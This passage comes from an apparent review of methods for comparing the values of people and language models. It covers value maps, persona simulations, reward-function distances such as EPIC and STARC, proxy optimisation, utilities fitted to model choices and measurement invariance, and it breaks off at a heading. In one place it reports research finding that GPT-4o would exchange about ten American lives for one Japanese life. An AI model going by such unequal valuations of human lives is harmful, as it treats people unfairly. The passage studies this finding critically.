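Sampling error also makes models look more structured than they are. The correlation between two unrelated answers typically differs from zero by about 0.10 with 100 conversations, the minimum that Libovický recommends, and by 0.03 with 1,200 people, the size of the smallest national sample. Over thousands of pairs of questions, these errors increase both the norm and the distance.

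### Comparing maps of values

Researchers often turn the correlations among values into a map instead of comparing them directly. Multidimensional scaling places each value on a plane so that the more positively two values correlate, the closer together they lie. For human data, the result is roughly Schwartz's circle.

A map has no natural orientation, so two maps may look different only because one is rotated. Procrustes analysis removes this difference. If X and Y are tables of coordinates with one row per value, both centred at zero, it finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

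‖XQ − Y‖².

Researchers usually also rescale the maps to a common size, so that the remaining sum of squared differences, called the disparity, runs from 0 to 1. If ten values are evenly spaced on a circle, swapping two neighbours gives a disparity of 0.07, and swapping two opposite values gives 0.64.

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two maps without rotating either one. The researcher calculates the distance between every pair of items within each map, then correlates the two lists of distances. Rotation is unnecessary because it doesn't change the distances within a map.

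*Beyond Value Benchmarks* used both methods. Its 35 participants, from 22 countries, sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, from eight in each end column to 28 in the middle one. This procedure, called a Q-sort, gives every respondent the same average and spread, so differences in how people use a scale can't affect the result. Twelve language models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and the researchers assigned the ranks to the same columns.

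For the human map, the researchers calculated correlations between people, rather than between statements, to find groups who had sorted the statements alike. They found three shared viewpoints, which they called Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Each statement's coordinates were its positions in the typical sorts for these three viewpoints. For each model, they derived three coordinates per statement from the main ways the model's ten rankings differed.

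The highest similarity after Procrustes rotation, expressed as a correlation, was 0.372, for GPT-5.1, and the highest representational similarity was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers treat Procrustes values near zero as weak correspondence, but because the method uses the most favourable rotation, even unrelated maps will score above zero. I would expect about 0.12 for 140 statements with three random coordinates each. Eight of the 19 scores that the researchers could calculate were below 0.15, so they provide little evidence of any resemblance. The scores of 0.37 are clearly above the level expected by chance, but still low.

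Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have no score at either temperature, and Gemini 3 Flash has none at temperature zero, because all ten rankings in each case were identical. A model that always gives the same ranking has definite priorities, but a structure can only be calculated from differences between its runs.

### Differences between people and differences between runs

These identical rankings show a problem with the comparison. The human structure in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* comes from differences between people, while the model structure comes from differences between repeated runs of one model. If one person with settled views sorted the statements in the same order ten times, their rankings would have no measurable structure either.

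The scores also seem to depend on how much a model's answers vary. Among the nine models with a score at temperature zero, those with less stable rankings tended to have higher Procrustes similarity to people (rank correlation −0.75). GPT-5.1 had the highest similarity and the least stable rankings. When the researchers reworded its prompt, the average rankings from the different wordings correlated at only 0.10, so it is hard to treat their structure as the structure of the model's values.

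People differ in their values partly because of upbringing, experience and temperament. Without a persona, a model's runs differ mainly because of random draws. An early draw can affect later answers in the same conversation, because the model computes each answer from the text so far. If a model happens to endorse tradition in its third answer, it may be more likely to endorse religion in its tenth. The resulting correlations show which answers the model tends to combine, but their human counterpart would be the variation within one person.

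There is some evidence that this variation has a similar pattern in people. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values that participants showed in their conversations, normalised the ratings for each participant, and correlated them across conversations. The average correlation fell from 0.26 for neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle to −0.17 for opposing ones. Comparing a model's answers across situations may therefore be more informative than comparing them across random draws.

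To compare a model with a population, researchers can give the model many personas. Its answers then differ for reasons closer to those that make people differ, but the correlations between answers tend to be too strong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the demographic and political profiles of real respondents to American surveys. Correlations between answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as in people. The simulated people also followed their party's line much more closely than real people do, with party identification explaining 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

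Adding randomness only appears to correct this, because noise pulls every correlation towards zero. If noise halved all of Model C's correlations, its distance from people would fall from 1.07 to 0.17, but its answers would be less consistent and no more human. Bang and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each simulated person answered the same question twice. In their main test with the model Qwen, methods such as raising the temperature or adding a life story had correlation errors of 1.46 to 1.87, compared with 1.10 for two samples of real people. But the simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people. When the researchers made four of these simulations answer about as consistently as people, the errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.54.

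The paper's own method gives each persona lasting differences from its party, such as more conservative views on taxes than most people who share its politics. Its error was 1.68, and its personas were 95% as consistent as humans. A low correlation distance is therefore better evidence of human-like structure when each persona also answers consistently.

The way a model receives the questions also matters. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return a separate probability distribution for each question instead of writing text. Of the 47 ordinary language models it tested, 33 reproduced the pattern of human correlations better than any decision model. One likely reason is that an ordinary model can take its earlier answers into account, but the prompt formats also differed between the two kinds of model.

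### Recovering Schwartz's circle

Some models do reproduce Schwartz's circle when researchers give them suitable personas. Rozen and colleagues ran six models 300 times with each of five prompts at two temperatures. They made a map of the 19 refined values for each set of answers and compared it with a map based on 53,472 people. These are the sums of squared differences after Procrustes analysis:

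| Prompt | Range across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| No persona | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Name and title | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Short biography written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| One stated value | 0.10 to 0.23 |

If the maps are the same size, two unrelated arrangements of 19 values differ by about 0.9 on average. GPT-4 without a persona scored 0.92, so it did no better than chance. Its answers also varied little between runs, which makes any correlations unreliable.

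The prompts that stated one value produced the results closest to people's, but they also supplied part of the structure. Each prompt told the model to answer as someone who holds one of the 19 values, such as protecting the natural environment, and together the prompts covered all 19. Rozen and colleagues found that the stated value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and more distant values scored lower. For five of the six models, the scores followed a wave around the circle.

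This wave is enough to produce the human pattern. Suppose a value at angle θ on the circle scores cos(θ − α) when the prompt names the value at angle α. If the prompts are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is

r = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

Neighbouring values then have correlations close to 1 and opposite values a correlation of −1, so the map is a perfect circle. The circle depends both on the researchers' even spread of priorities and on the model's knowledge of which values belong near the one named in the prompt. If a model raised only the named value, every pair of values would correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06, and the map would not be a circle.

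As with any persona, the result shows what models have learned about people rather than how their own priorities are structured. But a close match does not always require a stated value. Gemma 2 9B reached 0.12 with names alone and 0.11 with stated values at the same temperature, and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details (0.15) than with stated values (0.17).

Yehudai and colleagues, who also built their populations from value prompts, calculate similarity by subtracting the disparity from one and multiplying by 100. Across seven models and five ways of weighting the personas, the scores ranged from 71.1 to 88.4. For comparison, if ten values were evenly spaced on a circle, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours would give a score of 85, and a random order would average below 20. The models therefore recovered most of the arrangement, with some local errors.

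The choice of model affected these scores more than the weighting did. Average scores ranged from 74.5 to 86.7 across models, but only from 78.8 to 82.8 across weightings. The study reports no score for models without value prompts, so it doesn't show how much the prompts improved the match.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared the directions in a model's internal activity associated with values it expresses unprompted to those associated with values a prompt asks for. The components that the two sets shared formed clusters matching Schwartz's broader groups of values, while the components that differed did not reproduce the circle. This fits the idea that the circle reflects what the model has learned about value concepts in general, rather than anything specific to the values it expresses by default.

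### Factor structure and agreement by chance

Researchers can also summarise correlations with factor analysis, which explains the answers to many questions by a few underlying factors. A question's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are related. To compare a factor in people with one in a model, researchers often use Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σᵢ xᵢ² · Σᵢ yᵢ²),

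where xᵢ and yᵢ are question i's loadings in the two groups. This is the cosine similarity of the loadings, so it too can be close to 1 when the order is reversed. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.85 indicate fair similarity.

*Plausible but Not Valid* tested how much of this agreement is due to chance. It gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer four questionnaires about work as those employees would. For each questionnaire, it compared the three-factor structure of the models' answers with that of answers from 263 real employees. To find the chance level, it shuffled the question labels of the models' loadings 500 times and recalculated the coefficient each time.

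| Questionnaire | Average coefficient | Average after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 |
| Attitudes toward change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 |

Work engagement had the highest coefficient, but 10 of the 37 models were within the range expected by chance. The lower coefficient for work performance is much stronger evidence, since all 30 models for which the factor analysis worked were above chance. Even shuffled loadings can produce a high coefficient when they are all positive and similar in size, because which loading belongs to which question then makes little difference. The researchers also matched each model's factors to the most similar human ones, which raises the coefficient.

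None of these questionnaires measures values, but the problem is likely to affect value questionnaires too. People's ratings of different values mostly correlate positively, so without centring, many loadings on the main factor will be positive. The same shuffling test would give a proper chance level for the Procrustes scores in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*.

Beating chance is a low standard. For the correlations among all 68 questions, *Plausible but Not Valid* compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the answer distributions and correlations of its data. The copula was fitted to the answers of the 163 employees whose profiles the models had not received. Its correlations matched the human pattern at 0.81, the same as the best language model, while the real answers of the 100 employees reached 0.92. In the models' answers, an average of 67% of the pairs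 of subscales within a questionnaire were too closely related to count as separate by a standard test, compared with 33% in people's answers.

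## Comparing reward functions and utilities

The distances described so far compare the answers that people and models give. But when we worry about an AI system's values, we usually want to know what would happen if the system acted on them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, have developed distances that address this more directly.

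In reinforcement learning, an agent moves from state to state by taking actions. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step, in which the agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible return. If an agent follows a policy that suits someone else's reward function, my regret is the difference, under my reward function, between the optimal return and the return of that policy.

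### Why ordinary distance fails

The simplest case is a single choice. Suppose a medical treatment has three possible outcomes, and a person and some invented agents assign them these rewards:

| | Cure | No change | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (R) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 100R | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 0.01R | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| −0.01R | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Model E | 1 | −1 | 0 |

R and 100R rank the outcomes in the same order and lead to the same choice between any two gambles on them, but they are 140 apart in Euclidean distance. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only 0.03, although they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same problem occurs with reward functions over many steps.

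A useful distance must therefore ignore multiplication by a positive number. It should also ignore a constant added to every outcome, since this changes no choice. The Pearson correlation ρ, which also served to compare profiles, ignores both. The Pearson distance turns it into a pseudometric:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This distance is 0 for R and 100R, 1 for 0.01R and −0.01R, and about 0.71 for two unrelated reward functions. The distance between the person and Model E is 0.5. If a cure is possible, Model E chooses it, so the person's regret is 0. If no cure is possible, Model E chooses harm over no change, and the regret is 1. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses an example of this kind to criticise the usual way of checking a reward function, which is to train an agent on it and watch how it behaves. The agent may behave well only because it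 never meets a situation where the difference affects its choice.

### Potential shaping and EPIC

Over several steps, reward functions can also differ in when they pay. Suppose an agent goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal, with γ = 0.9. One reward function pays 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another pays 4.5 and 5, which also gives 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The second is a shaped version of the first. Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward to

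R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 5 at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere. The agent gains 4.5 on entering the midpoint and loses 5 on leaving, or 4.5 after discounting, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. Shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy for every reward function and environment.

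Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both shaping and scale. Its first step, canonicalisation, puts each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which cancels the potential of s, and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, which cancels the potential of s′. The last term removes any constant. If we draw the three states in the example with equal probability, and the first reward function pays nothing for any other step, canonicalisation gives these results:

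| | First function | Shaped function | Both in standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to midpoint | 0 | 4.5 | 2.00 |
| Midpoint to goal | 10 | 5 | 5.67 |

EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two standard forms over a sample of steps. This removes the effect of scale, so the distance is zero for any two reward functions that differ only in shaping and positive scaling.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If one agent follows an optimal policy for R and another follows an optimal policy for a second reward function, the regret by R is at most

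16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of R's rewards. K is 1 at best and grows if the sample under-represents steps that the optimal policies take. The bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.9, regret can't exceed 20 anyway, and even with K = 1 the bound only falls below 20 when the distance is under 0.125.

In a simulated maze, EPIC predicted success much better than this bound suggests. Two learned reward functions within about 0.1 of the true one produced agents with average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true rewards. Two others, at distances between 0.40 and 0.93, produced returns of −27 and −31. But the measured distance depends on which steps are sampled. Another reward function matched the true one except near a false goal, where it gave higher rewards, and the agent trained on it scored −30. This function's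 distance from the true one was 0.017 on a sample of random movements and practically zero on an expert's path, because neither often came near the false goal. A mixture of the two samples gave a distance of 0.40.

### Knowledge of the environment

The random draws in EPIC's formula include steps that can't happen, such as a jump straight from the start to the goal. Gleave and colleagues included them because a step that is impossible during training may become possible where the agent is later used. In one of their examples, a grid with a cliff, two reward functions have the same optimal policy as long as the agent never slips. On slippery ground, only one of them makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27 whether or not the ground is slippery.

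However, a reward function learned from data may give arbitrary numbers for impossible steps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, which no training data would cover, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample states that the agent could reach from s and s′. The rest of the calculation is like EPIC's.

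Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances, EPIC and DARD, on a simulated robot arm. One reward function, learned by regression on known rewards, led to a return of 82. Another, learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, led to only 33. With steps sampled from random actions, the second function was slightly closer to the true reward function under EPIC (0.165 against 0.182), while the first was closer under DARD (0.050 against 0.064). DARD ranked the two correctly, but the small gap between its distances was a poor guide to the large difference in performance. They also found DARD unreliable where neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned function then dominate the comparison.

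### STARC and worst-case regret

Skalse and colleagues start from the exact condition under which two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment. The functions may differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. They may also divide reward differently among an action's possible results, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other is equivalent to a reward of 5 for both.

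STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that ignore exactly these differences. The researcher first canonicalises each reward function, then divides it by its overall size, and finally measures the distance between the results. The simplest way to canonicalise is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now a state that action a may lead to, and V is the return from each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The formula measures how much better or worse it is to take action a in state s than to follow the fixed policy there. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike.

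The main theorems concern worst-case regret. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that the second reward function rates at least as highly. Let W be the largest loss that such a switch can cause by the first reward function, divided by the gap between that function's best and worst possible returns. Then

L · d ≤ W ≤ U · d,

where d is the STARC distance, and L and U are positive constants that do not depend on the two reward functions. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss. The lower bound means that a large distance is never a false alarm, since some switch would cause a substantial loss. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, though they can still disagree about which of two models is closer to a person.

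EPIC has neither property. Its bound compares regret with the size of the rewards, which can be misleading when the agent has little influence on them. If the best policy earns 1,000 and the worst earns 999, a loss of 0.9 is tiny relative to the rewards but is 90% of the gap between the two policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies alike in every environment. They raise similar doubts about DARD, which has no proven regret bound and whose last term can still depend on impossible steps.

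This criticism partly reflects a difference in purpose. Gleave and colleagues had already shown that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. For example, if the agent moves at random whatever action it takes, all policies have the same return and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by holding the environment fixed. That suits a factory robot better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's developer can't expect it to face only one set of circumstances.

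The experiment also favours STARC's assumptions, because it measured regret in the same environments used to calculate the distances. It compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. With Euclidean norms, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. EPIC's correlation fell from 0.778 to 0.052 when the norm was the largest absolute value.

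In larger environments, researchers have to estimate STARC distances from samples. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and its shaped version was 0.90, though the true distance is 0. The estimate for a reward function and its negative was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates were in the right order, but sampling noise pulled both towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated reward functions.

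### Sparse data

Missing data also make distances that average over many steps less reliable. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a grid of 100 squares, which has 10,000 pairs of origin and destination. An agent that can only move to neighbouring squares makes fewer than 400 different moves. In a smaller test, they applied 1,000 random shapings to one reward function and canonicalised the same step each time. With complete data, EPIC gave the same result every time, as it should. The standard deviation of the results was 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

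Their alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds four averages to EPIC's three. Five of the seven use steps that the sample is likely to contain. The other two use steps that are more often missing, but the sample is likely to contain some of them. To test SRRD, the researchers tried to identify which agent a reward function came from by finding the most similar functions of known origin. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. When the rewards were the scores of the game StarCraft II, for example, accuracy was 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. SRRD's advantage was usually smaller with reward functions inferred from behaviour, which would be the relevant kind for people. Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC because estimating V can take about as much computation as training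 an agent, and they did not include it in their tests.

### The cost of an omitted value

All these guarantees assume that the researcher compares complete reward functions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent whose objective, called a proxy, covers only some of the things a person values. Because resources are limited, the agent can always raise the proxy a little by taking resources from the things the proxy omits.

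An example adapted from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows the effect. A person's utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest, at 6.64, when x = y = 3.32. An agent that maximises x alone pushes y to its lowest possible value. If that value is 0, x and utility both reach 4.25. If it is −100, x is only 0.07 higher, at 4.32, and utility falls to −95.7.

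Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it lie within finite limits, so that gains elsewhere can't make up for an unlimited fall in one attribute. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that increases with the attributes it covers eventually pushes utility to or below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

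Neth objects that omitted attributes may not be able to fall that far. If the agent in the example starts at x = y = 2 and y can't go below 0, maximising x raises utility from 4 to 4.25. The theorem also excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now, though not arbitrarily worse, which seems a more realistic warning.

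Closeness on the measured values therefore need not limit the loss. A questionnaire that asked only about happiness would show no difference between the agent and the person. STARC's upper bound still holds, because the complete functions x and x + y are not close. If x and y are independent and have equal variance, the Pearson distance between x and x + y is 0.38, but a researcher would have to know about y to calculate it. Schwartz's questionnaire has no portrait of someone who wants AI systems to remain under human control, so two respondents with identical profiles could disagree completely about that.

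### Utilities fitted to choices

The main obstacle to using these distances on people and language models is that neither has a reward function we can observe directly. Researchers can try to infer one from behaviour, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, one that gives the same reward for every step makes any behaviour optimal. Developers train many language models with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing the reward model with the values of the resulting language model.

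They instead estimated utilities from choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected the comparisons likely to be most informative.

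The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the observed choices.

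The choices do not determine the zero point or the unit of these utilities. If we add 10 to every mean, or double every mean and every standard deviation, all the probabilities stay the same. Researchers therefore set them by convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets every σ to 1, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) centres each model's utilities on zero. With σ fixed at 1, the unit is the noise in the respondent's choices. A model that chooses x over y 98% of the time gets a gap of 2.9, while one that does so 76% of the time gets a gap of 1, but the first model may only be more consistent. Gambles would provide a better unit. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes, if a respondent maximises expected utility, choices between gambles fix utilities up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, both of which the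 Pearson distance ignores.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models by the cosine similarity of their utilities over the same outcomes. This measure does not depend on the unit of utility, but it does depend on the zero point, so it is only meaningful if all the utilities share a convention for zero, such as setting each model's mean utility to zero. More capable models tended to have more similar utilities. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data cause this convergence. Noise could also explain part of it, because the less capable models chose less consistently, which would lower their measured similarity. If half the variance in each of two models' fitted utilities were noise, the fitted utilities would correlate at only 0.5 even if the underlying utilities were identical.

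The finding is about how similar models are to each other, not to people. To compare political values, the researchers fitted utilities for 150 policy proposals and added more than 30 politicians and party averages. The language models clustered tightly on the resulting map, consistent with earlier reports that their answers lean left. However, the politicians' choices were predicted by another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the map shows distances from those predictions rather than from the politicians' actual choices.

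Researchers could put the same choices to people, but 500 outcomes require thousands of comparisons, so they would have to pool many respondents. They could not then tell disagreement between respondents from noise in each respondent's answers. If 76% of people firmly prefer x and 24% firmly prefer y, the fitted utility gap is 1, the same as for a single respondent who chooses x 76% of the time.

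Fitted utilities also show how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, which a profile can't. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. For each country, they fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values, so an error of size a in Δb changes the rate by a factor of about 2.7. The prompts also did not let the model express indifference, an option that a later re-test added.

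Assigning each outcome a single utility only makes sense if the choices are coherent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, which supports the approach. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test, under which if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. All the models it tested violated this rule more than chance would explain. A single ordering with the same noise for every outcome can't produce such violations, so they are the clearest evidence against fits that set every σ to 1. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, which can explain some of the violations. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied outcomes in ordered steps and found clear overall trends in most models' preferences, but strict monotonicity averaged 59.5%,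 while a coherent respondent would score near 100%.

Fitted utilities also only partly predict behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. These are still verbal answers, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between fitted utilities and what models do.

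Even with perfect data, a high correlation over many outcomes would guarantee little about any one choice. Suppose a model's utilities for 500 outcomes match a person's exactly, except that the model swaps the best and worst outcomes, which lie three standard deviations above and below the average. The correlation is 0.93 and the Pearson distance is 0.19. But if the model had to choose between those two outcomes, it would choose the person's worst, and the person's regret would be as large as possible.

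## Whether a question measures the same thing in people and in models

Comparing profiles directly assumes that a model's score means the same thing as a person's. That would be wrong if, for example, the model gave about the same score to every portrait. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they began comparing countries, because people in different countries may understand a question or use the answer scale differently. They developed tests of measurement invariance to detect such differences, and researchers now apply the same reasoning to language models.

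### The factor model and the levels of invariance

Psychologists usually treat a value as a latent variable, which nobody can observe directly but which influences the answers to several questions. For a single question, the factor model is

x = ν + λξ + ε,

where x is the answer, ξ is the strength of the value in the respondent, and ε is random error. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept ν is the expected answer when ξ is zero. Two people who care equally about benevolence can still answer differently if ν differs between their countries, for example because one translation makes the helpful person in the portrait sound more admirable.

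A question is fully invariant if respondents with the same ξ give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In practice, researchers test weaker conditions one after another. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out which comparison each level permits:

| Level | What the groups must share | What researchers may compare |
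|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The above, and the loadings λ | Relations among values, such as covariances |
| Scalar | The above, and the intercepts ν | Average scores as well |

To run the tests, a researcher first lets each group have its own loadings and intercepts, then forces the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts too, and checks at each step how much worse the statistical model fits the data. A common measure of fit is the CFI, which is 1 for a perfect fit. A drop of more than about 0.01 from one step to the next counts against invariance.

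Equal loadings are not enough for comparing averages. If two groups share a loading, the gap between their average answers is

Δx = Δν + λΔξ,

so it reflects only a gap in the value itself if Δν is zero. Distances between rankings or profiles therefore need scalar invariance. Distances between patterns of correlation need at least metric invariance, and also similar amounts of random error, because error weakens correlations. Comparing the answer distributions for one question needs none of this, provided the conclusion is about the answers and not about the values behind them.

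### What a shifted intercept does to a distance

Suppose we add universalism to the running example, and the population scores 4.0 on it. Two new models, F and G, hold all six values exactly as strongly as the population does. Model F's intercepts are 0.8 higher than the population's on every question, while Model G's are 0.8 higher only on the questions about benevolence and universalism, perhaps because its training rewarded agreement with anything that sounds kind.

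| | Benevolence | Universalism | Self-direction | Security | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population P | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Model F | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Model G | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Both true distances are zero, but Model F's Euclidean distance from the population is 1.96 and Model G's is 1.13. Centring reduces Model F's distance to zero but Model G's only to 0.92, because Model G's shift changed the shape of its profile. Universalism also moved from fourth place to second in Model G's ranking, so its Kendall distance is 2. Centring also makes Model G's other four scores look 0.27 points lower than people's.

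An invariance test could miss both shifts. If all the questions about a value have the same loading, λ, adding 0.8 to each of their intercepts has the same effect on the answers as raising the value by 0.8/λ. Both explanations fit the factor model equally well, so a researcher would find scalar invariance and conclude that Model G really cares more about benevolence. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because the test detects a shift only when it affects some questions about a value more than others.

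### How human groups have fared

In *Bringing values back in*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested the 21-item PVQ on 39,596 people in 20 countries, using European Social Survey interviews from 2002 and 2003. Within single countries, the answers supported only five to eight distinct values instead of ten, because some pairs correlated too strongly to separate. Of the 61 pairs they had to merge, 59 were neighbours on Schwartz's circle. For the joint analysis, they combined power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, leaving seven values. A distance calculated over all ten values from this questionnaire therefore relies on some distinctions that the answers barely support.

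With seven values, and a few questions that also loaded on a second value, one model fitted all 20 countries acceptably. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.91 and didn't change when the researchers made the loadings equal across countries, but it fell to 0.82 when they made the intercepts equal too. Researchers can therefore study how these values relate to things like attitudes towards immigration in all 20 countries, but they can't safely compare the average scores of all 20. The covariances among the seven values also differed between countries, which is a difference in value structure rather than a failure of measurement.

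One remedy is partial invariance, which requires only two questions per value to have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Davidov and colleagues achieved it for Denmark and Spain by letting five of the 21 intercepts differ. They found that Spaniards gave more importance to security (by 0.91 points), power and achievement (0.42), universalism and benevolence (0.12), and conformity and tradition (0.10). Danes gave more to hedonism (0.40) and self-direction (0.11), and the two groups did not differ on stimulation. Spaniards therefore score about 0.15 higher on average over the seven values. If we centre the scores, Spaniards come out slightly lower than Danes on universalism and benevolence and on conformity and tradition. We can't tell from partial invariance whether the higher average reflects Spaniards' values or how they use the scale, so it doesn't settle whether to centre.

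The World Values Survey has a worse record. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, names Alemán and Woods among the few researchers who had tested Inglehart's index of self-expression values across countries, and the index did not pass. Rudnev and Hermann Dülmer had tried a similar test earlier, but their models failed to converge because the countries differed too much.

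Newer remedies allow some differences between groups. In Bayesian approximate invariance, researchers assume that the differences in a loading or an intercept follow a bell curve around zero, with a small variance chosen in advance. A variance of 0.01 means that about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, applied this approach to Schwartz's values in the European Social Survey. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, it works best when many small differences cancel out. Large differences distort the results, because the method pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards the average.

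The alignment method starts with separate loadings and intercepts for every group. It then sets each group's average and variance on the latent variable so that as few loadings and intercepts as possible differ noticeably between groups. As a rule of thumb, it is reliable when fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts really differ. But it always selects the solution with the fewest noticeable differences, even if that solution is wrong. For Model G, it would count the extra 0.8 as a difference in the values themselves.

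Both methods also suit comparisons of many countries, most of which resemble one another. A comparison between one human population and one kind of non-human respondent has no majority of similar groups to anchor it.

### Whether failed tests matter

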